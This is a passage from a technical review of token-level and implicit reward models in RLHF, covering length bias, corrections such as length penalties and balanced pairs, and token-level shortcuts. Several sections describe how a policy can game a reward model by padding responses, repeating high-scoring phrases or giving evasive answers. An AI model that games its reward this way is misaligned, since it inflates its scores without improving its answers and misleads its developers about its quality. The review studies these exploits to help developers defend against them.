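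Newer models show similar growth. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a learned reward lengthened Qwen3-8B's average response on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. *CoLD* (2025) addresses length bias in process reward models, which score the steps of mathematical solutions.

Singhal and colleagues' results show that a strong length bias can arise without summing per-token scores, so switching to a last-token model may not prevent it. No study appears to have measured how much summing adds to the bias.

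### Averaging

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes the automatic gain from adding tokens with positive scores. An extra token then raises the answer's score only if it scores above the current average. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens that average 0.4, and the writer adds 20 tokens of useful detail that average 0.2. The sum rises from 8 to 12, but the average falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A model that averages token scores therefore favours short, dense answers, even when a reader wants the detail.

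Averaging doesn't prevent a policy from writing longer responses. In one experiment by Yin and colleagues, the policy received the average segment score as a single reward at the end of each response, and its responses to the AlpacaEval prompts grew from 1,473 to 2,079 characters. Some of this growth may have been useful, since its length-controlled win rate rose from 18.9% to 27.2%. The rest may reflect a preference for length that the reward model learned from the data.

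*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists dividing the reward by the response's length as a general correction for length bias. This makes sense for a summed score, but it can mislead with a last-token score, whose zero point is arbitrary. If a 100-token response and a 200-token response both have a reward of −2, they get −0.01 per token for the longer one and −0.02 for the shorter, so the longer one ranks higher. Adding 4 to both rewards would make them +2, and the shorter one would then rank higher.

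SimPO, a variant of DPO from 2024, applies the same idea to log-probabilities and drops the reference model:

R(x, y) = (β/T) Σ log π(a_t|s_t)

Log-probabilities are never positive, so without the division by length every extra token would lower the reward. The division removes this penalty, but an extra token then raises the reward if it is more predictable than the response's average token. Suppose β is 2 and a 50-token response has an average log-probability of −1, so its reward is −2. Adding 50 tokens of boilerplate, each with a 90% probability, raises the reward to about −1.1.

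### Length penalties

A direct remedy is to subtract a fixed amount α for every token:

R′ = R − αT = Σ (r_t − α)

In a summed model, a linear length penalty of α per token is the same as lowering every token score by α. It is hard to choose an α that removes the bias towards long responses without also discouraging useful detail.

Singhal and colleagues tried a linear length penalty during PPO. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed because the reward did not increase. On RLCD, the penalty reduced the average response from 94 to 72 tokens, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Other changes had mixed results. For example, normalising the rewards by a running mean and standard deviation cut the average length on WebGPT from 230 to 128 tokens while keeping the win rate at 49%, but it lowered the win rate on RLCD to 41%.

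Ouyang and colleagues use a penalty that starts at a suggested length L. They multiply the score of the token at position t by

1 / (1 + e^(α(t − L) − 6))

This factor is almost 1 up to the suggested length. With α = 1, it falls to one half six tokens later and to nearly zero after twelve. With α = 0.5, the decline takes twice as long. In the experiment, responses became too long with α = 0.5, but their length stayed under control with α = 1. The experiment tracked the number of tokens, so it doesn't show how the penalty affected query quality.

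Multiplying positive scores by this factor never makes them negative, so extra tokens eventually stop adding to the reward but never reduce it. A run of irrelevant tokens, each with a score of 1, can still add about 5.5 points beyond the suggested length when α = 1, and about 11.5 points when α = 0.5. The method also requires developers to know roughly how long a good response should be, which is easier to estimate for a search query than for an essay.

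### A length term in the training loss

Instead of penalising the policy later, developers can account for length while fitting the preferences. Park and colleagues add a length term to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) + α(T_chosen − T_rejected) )

If the chosen response is longer, the length term already explains part of the choice, leaving less for the log-ratios to explain. Suppose the log-ratios are equal and α is 0.01. The pair's push is 0.50 if the responses are the same length, 0.40 if the chosen response is 40 tokens longer, and 0.60 if it is 40 tokens shorter. Pairs in which people chose the shorter response therefore have more effect on training.

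This reduced length substantially without a statistically significant change in win rate. It is more useful to compare models that write equally long responses, since ordinary DPO can also produce shorter ones if a large β keeps it close to the reference model. At equal length, the length-corrected models had win rates close to 20% higher than ordinary DPO on dialogue and close to 15% higher on summaries. GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, was the judge, so a preference for brevity probably doesn't explain the result.

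*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses a similar term in an explicit reward model. It splits the reward into a quality component and a length component, ρT, and includes both in the loss so that the network can learn mainly about quality.

In a summed model, the output layer already contributes bT to the score, so the data determine only b + ρ. If training can adjust both, it may reach ρ = 0.05 and b = 0, or ρ = 0 and b = 0.05, with the same loss. Removing the length term ρT afterwards would correct the first model but not the second. Developers would need to set ρ separately, or hold the average token score near zero while fitting ρ.

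### Side effects of removing length

Correcting for length can replace a bias towards long responses with another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against a reward model that gives each response one score. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each penalty.

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that reward models rely on several correlated features, such as length and a confident tone. When one feature no longer increases the reward, the policy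 can gain reward through another.

Park and colleagues' experiments might not have revealed such a change, because a win rate can stay the same while a model becomes more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases in preference learning. None of the papers reported enough evidence to show that its method removed a bias without shifting it to another feature or lowering the true reward.

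They trace part of the problem to how developers estimate corrections. A common method measures how strongly the reward depends on length in a test set, then subtracts that dependence. This removes any linear dependence on length in that test set, but the policy writes different text, where the dependence may be different. More flexible corrections have the same weakness. *CoLD* describes one that estimates the usual reward at each length from responses of similar length, again using a particular set of texts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on what policies write after optimisation, and tracking confidence and sycophancy as well as length and correctness.

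*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a better result with a method that rescales rewards within each group of sampled responses. Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average response length rose from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. This shows that large gains on this benchmark don't require longer answers, though a benchmark score can't rule out the side effects that Lamparth and colleagues found.

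### Centring the scores

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends centring, which subtracts the policy's mean reward for a prompt from the reward of each response. This stabilises training but doesn't correct a length bias, because it lowers the reward of every response to the prompt by the same amount.

A summed model needs centring at the level of tokens. Subtracting c from every token score gives

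R′ = Σ (r_t − c) = R − cT

Subtracting a constant c from each token's score penalises length. If c is the mean token score on a set of reference responses, an extra token raises the reward only if it scores above that mean, so adding typical text leaves the reward roughly unchanged. The drawback is that useful but ordinary text, such as a necessary explanation with slightly below-average scores, lowers the reward.

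The right value of c can also change during training. Suppose c is set to 0.30, the mean token score on the reference responses, and the policy learns to write tokens that average 0.35. Each extra token then adds an average of 0.05 to the summed score, so the policy can gain 5 points by writing 100 more tokens with the same average score. Updating c during training would remove this incentive, but it would also keep changing the objective the policy is trained on.

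### Balancing the pairs

Developers can also remove the length difference from the data by keeping only pairs of equal length, or by balancing the pairs so that the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter, by similar amounts.

For a summed model, balanced pairs are better than equal-length ones. If both responses in every pair have the same length, b cancels in every comparison, so the labels have no effect on it. A model that starts with b = 0.05 will keep it unless some other part of training, such as weight decay, reduces it. The equal-length clips used by Christiano and colleagues also left b undetermined, but its value matters once the model scores responses of different lengths. With balanced pairs, a positive b makes the model wrong whenever the shorter response wins, and a negative b whenever the longer one does, so if length is the only feature, the best fit is b = 0.

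Singhal and colleagues tested balancing on their last-token models, using bins of ten tokens for the length gaps. They also tried augmenting the training data. The table gives accuracy on held-out preferences, then the correlation between reward and length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
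| Augmented | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed most of the correlation with length on two of the three datasets, but accuracy fell by seven to nine points on all of them. On WebGPT, accuracy was barely above chance, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so equalising the length gaps was not enough to stop the model from preferring long responses. Augmentation reduced the correlation on every dataset without lowering accuracy, but a substantial correlation remained.

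### Training on the average and maximising the sum

Some systems train the reward model on average token scores but then use PPO to maximise the sum of those scores. This can bring back the length incentive that averaging was meant to remove.

Training on average scores leaves the zero point of the token scores undetermined. Adding a constant c to every score raises both averages in a pair by c, so the loss doesn't change. But it raises the summed score of a response with T tokens by cT. If response A has 100 tokens that average 0.5, and response B has 200 tokens that average 0.3, A has the higher average but B has the higher sum, 60 to 50.

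| Constant added to every token score | Average: A, B | Chance that A is preferred, by averages | Sum: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 55% | 30, 20 |
| 0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 55% | 50, 60 |
| +0.2 | 0.7, 0.5 | 55% | 70, 100 |

The reward model fits the preferences equally well in all three rows, but PPO would favour A in the first row and B in the other two. If most token scores are negative, the policy can increase its reward by writing less. Re-centring the scores before PPO sets the zero point deliberately.

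The KL penalty also reduces the reward for each token, but usually only slightly. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Yin and colleagues use, an average log-ratio of 0.1 subtracts 0.001 per token. A constant of 0.01 added to every token score would be ten times as large as this penalty.

Yin and colleagues' system has this mismatch, although they normalise the segment scores by position before PPO. Their comparison of normalisation methods is the closest thing to a test of it. The starting model's responses averaged 1,473 characters.

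| Normalisation before PPO | Average characters | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,446 | 19.64% |
| Mean and spread of all segments | 2,420 | 17.34% |
| Mean and spread of final segments | 2,551 | 20.30% |
| Mean and spread by position | 2,257 | 31.05% |

The position-based method gave the shortest responses and by far the best win rate. But an undetermined constant can't explain the whole pattern, because subtracting one overall mean should have removed most of such a constant, and it shortened responses by only 1% compared with no normalisation.

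Position may explain this, because openings tend to score low. Subtracting a single mean gives openings negative rewards and tends to give later segments positive ones, so a policy already past the opening gains by continuing. The third row doesn't fit this explanation. If later segments score higher, subtracting the mean of the final segments should give most other segments negative rewards and shorten the responses, but the responses in that row were the longest of all. Each figure appears to come from one training run, so some of the differences may be noise.

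The main comparison doesn't show a consistent length effect either. Each cell gives the average response length, first in characters on AlpacaEval and then in tokens on Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | Before PPO | Single reward | Token rewards | Segment rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini Instruct | 1,473, 490 | 2,164, 623 | 1,940, 533 | 2,257, 593 |
| Phi3.1-mini SFT | 1,271, 476 | 1,542, 524 | 1,687, 525 | 1,795, 585 |
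| Llama-3 SFT | 1,221, 469 | 2,218, 513 | 1,744, 622 | 2,264, 616 |

PPO lengthened responses with every kind of reward. With Llama-3, token rewards led to responses that were 21% shorter than those from a single reward on AlpacaEval, but 21% longer on Arena-Hard. Summing scores from a model trained on averages therefore didn't always produce longer responses than using a single reward. These results can't isolate the effect of training on averages and then summing, because the three methods used different reward models.

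*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* has the same mismatch. Its reward model learns from average token scores, but PPO then receives each token's score as a separate reward. The paper describes no re-centring and reports no response lengths, so longer responses could account for part of its small gain from token rewards. The training data may also have encouraged longer responses, since the preferred response is longer than the original in all four edits that the paper prints.

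## Which token-level shortcuts do these models learn, and can a policy exploit them?

Besides favouring long responses, a reward model can favour particular words. A token-level shortcut is a word or phrase that scores well because it was common in preferred responses, whether or not it improves the response being scored. Suppose "Certainly!" opens 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones, independently within each pair. When only one response in a pair has it, that response is the chosen one 69% of the time. A reward model that uses only this phrase would give it a score of log(0.36/0.16), or 0.81. A policy can then raise its reward by 0.81 by opening every answer with "Certainly!", even if the phrase never made an answer better.

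### Paraphrased responses

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same base models, using the same preference pairs and Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit models applied a linear layer to the final hidden state, and the implicit models summed log-ratios.

Their simplest test used statements that a person might agree or disagree with. The chosen responses all agreed, in one of four wordings such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones all disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". After training on 80 statements, the models ranked responses with new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The table gives averages over four small base models.

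| Responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original wordings | 100% | 100% |
| New wordings, statements used in training | 100% | 2.2% |
| New wordings, new statements | 100% | 1.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models ranked almost every reworded pair backwards. The wording may have contributed. Half of the original rejected wordings begin with "My" and none of the chosen ones do, so training makes "My" less likely as a first word. Both of the new agreeing responses begin with "My". This is a token-level shortcut, but it makes the 2% a poor estimate of how often paraphrasing would reverse an ordinary preference.

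Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and another on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. Each cell gives the explicit models' accuracy first and the implicit models' second.

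| Test set | Trained on chat | Trained on maths |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2%, 64.6% | 48.7%, 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7%, 57.9% | 46.7%, 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5%, 61.6% | 48.4%, 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2%, 61.2% | 48.5%, 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4%, 59.3% | 97.1%, 97.2% |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3%, 73.7% | 98.8%, 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4%, 83.0% | 60.4%, 74.0% |

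After training on chat, the explicit models were 10.8 points more accurate than the implicit ones on the paraphrased responses, but they were already 10.6 points more accurate on the originals. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by between six and seven points, and translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit ones. These results show that the implicit models were less accurate, but not that rewording hurt them more. Razin and colleagues also attribute the gap on the original test set to sensitivity to rewording, since its responses express familiar content in new words. That is plausible, but a general lack of accuracy would produce the same numbers. Nikulkov's implicit models also did worse than ordinary reward models on full responses.

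The models trained on maths are stronger evidence. Explicit and implicit models both scored 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which also compare solutions but come from another dataset, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones were near chance. Implicit models trained on general chat scored 73.7% on the same pairs, so what the implicit models learned from RewardMATH was specific to that dataset. But the two datasets may differ in more than wording, so we can't attribute the result entirely to tokens.

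When the subject changed, the implicit models often did as well or better. They led on code by 7.6 points after one kind of training and by 13.6 after the other. Razin and colleagues do not establish why.

### Why implicit models depend on exact tokens

To explain the difference, Razin and colleagues work out how training on one pair changes the reward of some other response. They hold the hidden states fixed, so that only the last layer learns. For an explicit last-token model the change is

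change in R′ = η(1 − p) h′·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

where each h is a response's final hidden state, h′ belongs to the other response, η is the learning rate and p is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. The words matter only through the hidden states. These tend to reflect meaning, so a label that favours "yes" can also raise the reward of "certainly".

In an implicit model, every token k of the other response interacts with every token l of the chosen one:

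change in R′ from the chosen response = ηβ²(1 − p) Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl h′_k·h_l

The rejected response contributes the same kind of term with a minus sign. Here h′_k and h_l are the hidden states just before the two tokens, and the coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves:

ρ_kl = [1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0] − P_l(token k) − P_k(token l) + Σ_v P_k(v) P_l(v)

P_k and P_l are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions. The value of ρ is positive when the tokens are identical but can be negative when they differ, especially if each is likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

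Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers and people prefer "yes" to "no". The table gives the effect of one small training step, up to a common positive factor.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Effect of choosing "yes" | Effect of rejecting "no" | Total change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
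| nope | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Choosing "yes" lowers "certainly" more than "nope", because "certainly" was more likely. Rejecting "no" cancels that difference, so the two unseen words end up with the same change, and the model has learned nothing about which of them is better.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both kinds of model can fit the training data perfectly, the learning rate is small enough, and the reference model is the one that training started from. The implicit model's accuracy on pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training is then exactly 50%, however long training lasts. One linear rule separates the chosen from the rejected hidden states in the training data by the widest margin, and the explicit model eventually gets right every pair that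 this rule gets right.

This difference arises because the two models use the token at different points. An implicit model computes its hidden state before it processes "certainly", then uses the word's own weights in the output layer, which training on the labels has not changed. An explicit model processes "certainly" first and scores the resulting hidden state.

These assumptions are strong, but the experiments did not rely on them. Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters, so the hidden states could change, and used longer responses. Accuracy on longer responses can also fall below the theorem's 50%, because some of their tokens appear in the training data, possibly on the wrong side of the preference.

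### Do implicit models struggle because they must also generate?

Implicit models may also be less accurate because the same model both scores and generates answers. To give a correct answer a higher reward, it must make that answer more likely relative to the reference model. If finding a correct answer is harder than checking one, this could limit the model's accuracy.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank answers without learning to generate them. An implicit reward model can give every correct answer a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one, while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). Ranking needs only a positive gap, so δ can be as small as 0.01, which gives a factor of about 2.7 with the β = 0.01 used in their experiments. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the reward model can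 rank perfectly and still generate correct answers fewer than three times in a billion.

One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is thought to be hard in general. With Pythia 1B and networks of ten points, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit model also wrote one route for each network in the training and test sets, but none was correct. An implicit model can therefore judge answers well without being able to generate correct ones, at least on this task.

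### Does the same problem affect an explicit sum?

Razin and colleagues' standard explicit models score only the final hidden state, so their results don't directly cover a model that sums scores from a linear layer. But the earlier formula for the change in one token score of a summed model leads to a similar result. Adding it up over the other response's tokens, with fixed hidden states and without the output layer's constant b, gives

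change in R′ = η(1 − p) H′·(H_chosen − H_rejected)

where H = Σ h_t is the sum of a response's hidden states. Multiplying out the sums gives

H′·H_chosen = Σ_k Σ_l h′_k·h_l

Every token interacts with every other, as in the implicit model, but the coefficient ρ is gone and each hidden state now includes the token it scores. Training on a label that favours "yes" can therefore raise the score of "certainly" if the two words produce similar hidden states. The mechanism that makes implicit models depend on exact tokens therefore does not carry over directly. This conclusion comes from a derivation rather than a measurement, and the derivation ignores changes in the hidden states during training.

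A summed model could still learn word-level shortcuts in another way. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a part e_v that depends only on the word v and a part c_t that depends on the context. If word v appears n_v times, then

H = Σ_v n_v e_v + Σ_t c_t

The first term is a weighted word count. If the vectors e_v for different words were at right angles, and context contributed nothing, training on a label for "yes" would not change the score of "certainly", as in an implicit model. If words with similar meanings had similar vectors, the score of "certainly" would move in the same direction as that of "yes". Real hidden states lie between these two cases. Summing also makes word counts easy to use, because each occurrence of a word adds its vector again, whereas a last-token model has to fit the counts into one hidden state.

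The closest measurement comes from another experiment by Razin and colleagues, who trained an explicit model on the mean of all the response's hidden states. With a linear layer, this is the same as averaging token scores. Using Llama 3.1 8B and the chat data, this model behaved much like the last-token model and handled rewording better than the implicit models. An implicit model without a reference model behaved like the ordinary implicit one. So neither the use of intermediate tokens nor the reference model seems to explain the gap. However, the experiment used only one base model, and it averaged token scores rather than summing them. A sum might behave differently on responses of unequal length.

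### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

A more direct way to look for shortcuts is to score words on their own. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

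These models output one reward for a whole response, not a sum of token scores that a user can inspect. The probe shows which single words a reward model scores highly as an answer, but not how much each word would add to the reward for a longer text.

Some of the preferences depend on capitalization. A model built on Llama 3.2 3B gave "LOVE" a reward of 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. Under Bradley-Terry, this gives "LOVE" a 72% chance of being preferred to "love".

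More troublingly, the same model gave "homosexuals" a score of −11.31, slightly below "jihadists" at −11.06. A smaller model from the same developer put "blacks" among its lowest-scoring words, close to "killers". Christian and colleagues think that such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses used for harmlessness training. If so, the models learned to penalise the words because of the responses they appeared in, which fits the definition of a shortcut. However, this explanation is inferred from the scores, not from a count of words in the training data.

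Christian and colleagues also report that reward models overvalue common words. On the "greatest thing" prompt, more frequent words had significantly higher rewards in eight of ten models. Positive words are also more common in English, and after correcting for this, the effect remained in five models. The same correction reduced the count from ten models to two for "best thing" but raised it from seven to eight for "worst thing". Some models therefore do favor common words, but how many depends on the prompt. Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words before preference training.

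The reward for a word depended on the question. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words tended to get higher rewards than positive ones. A few answers scored well on both questions, including "depends" and "impossible", which avoid the question. A policy could give such answers to almost any prompt.

### Repeating a phrase that scores well

A policy can exploit a summed reward by repeating a phrase that has a positive score, as long as the phrase keeps that score each time it appears. In the Canberra example, "Canberra" scores 1.4 and the full stop 0.2, so each further copy of "Canberra." would add 1.6 to the reward if the scores didn't change.

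| Extra copies | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.43 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 161.7 | 0.79 | 1.4 |

If a policy keeps copying a phrase whose tokens average 0.8, more than the rest of the answer, the sum of the token scores grows without limit. The average also rises, but it can't exceed 0.8. The maximum stays the same.

Each score depends on the text so far, so a good reward model would score repeated text lower. If every copy scored half as much as the one before, the extra copies together would add less than 1.6. But the model learns to penalize repetition only if the preference data contain repetitive responses. A competent language model rarely writes the same answer three times in a row, so the score of the third copy is mostly extrapolation.

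When each token's score is the change in a running forecast, as in TCRM, repetition raises the total score only if it raises the final forecast.

Implicit rewards are protected against repetition in a different way, because tokens that the reference model finds predictable can barely score above zero, and repeated text soon becomes predictable. Once the reference model gives each repeated token a 99% probability, 100 more of them can add at most about 0.1 to the total reward at β = 0.1.

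The danger with implicit rewards lies in text that the reference model considers very unlikely. Suppose a second policy maximises an implicit reward with its own KL penalty, of strength β′. If π_r is the implicit reward model, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^(β/β′)

With β′ = β, this is π_r itself. A weaker penalty raises the ratio to a power above 1, which exaggerates every change from preference training, including accidental ones. Suppose there are three possible responses, and training happened to make the rarest one ten times as likely.

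| Response | Reference | Implicit model (β′ = β) | Policy with β′ = β/2 | Policy with β′ = β/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 89% | 81% | 8% |
| Less common | 9.9% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Rare | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

The policy now usually gives a response that the reward model scores slightly too high. This can happen even if the response has no repetition and is no longer than the others.

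### KL penalties

The same penalty can limit repetition under an explicit sum, but the penalty for each extra copy of a phrase falls as the run continues, because language models tend to continue a repetition once it has started. Suppose the reference model gives the first extra "Canberra." a probability of 0.001, the second 0.1, the third 0.5 and every later one 0.95. A policy that writes the copies with near certainty incurs a total penalty of 6.9β for one copy and 12.3β for fifty, while the reward rises from 1.6 to 80.

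| | One extra copy | Fifty extra copies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gained | 1.6 | 80 |
| KL penalty | 6.9β | 12.3β |
| β needed to cancel the gain | 0.23 | 6.5 |

A penalty just strong enough to deter one copy would have to be 28 times as strong to deter fifty. A penalty that strong would also suppress most useful changes to the policy. A moderate β may still help in practice, because the policy has to discover the long run of copies first, and penalizing the early copies makes this less likely. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, which fits this account, but their reward models didn't sum token scores, so repetition didn't automatically raise the reward.

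### Ensembles

Another possible defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. This works against errors that the models don't share. If three models give a repeated phrase 1.6, 0.1 and −0.4 per copy, their average is still 0.43, so repetition still raises the score. If the lowest total is used instead, each copy lowers the score by 0.4.

Neither rule removes a shortcut that every model has learned. Members of an ensemble usually see the same preference data, so they can all learn that "Certainly!" is a good opening. They may also get the same biases from a shared base model. Christian and colleagues found that the word rankings of all ten of their reward models were positively correlated, and that the base model helped explain which ones agreed. Ensemble members built on different base models should therefore share fewer errors than members that differ only in random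 seed, although the study didn't test ensembles.

### Retraining on fresh samples

Retraining the reward model on the policy's current outputs addresses the lack of repetitive examples in its training data. Once the policy starts to repeat a phrase, a judge can compare that answer with a normal one and reject the repetitive one.

The sum helps correct the error quickly. Suppose the phrase has one learned score of 1.6, whatever its context, and the rejected response contains ten more copies than the chosen one. Training on this pair pushes the score down once for each extra copy, and each push is close to its maximum of 1 because the model scores the rejected response much higher. The total push is about 10, compared with 0.83 for a single extra copy. But the phrase's score also falls where the phrase is appropriate, unless the network learns to tell a first use from a repetition.

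Yang and colleagues built such retraining into their method. To keep the rewards accurate as the language model's output changes, they sample several texts from the current language model, rank them, and continue training the token-level reward model on the rankings. They do this only during the first half of the language model's training. In a preliminary study, this took 25 to 30% less compute than retraining throughout, without hurting performance much.

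Stopping retraining halfway could be riskier for a policy that maximises a summed reward, because a shortcut it finds in the second half would go uncorrected. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, repetition had little chance to raise the reward, since their summariser imitated reference texts and their prompts had a fixed length. Their automatic rankings also made new labels cheap. If people have to supply the labels, each round of retraining costs more and takes longer, and the policy can keep exploiting the old scores in the meantime.
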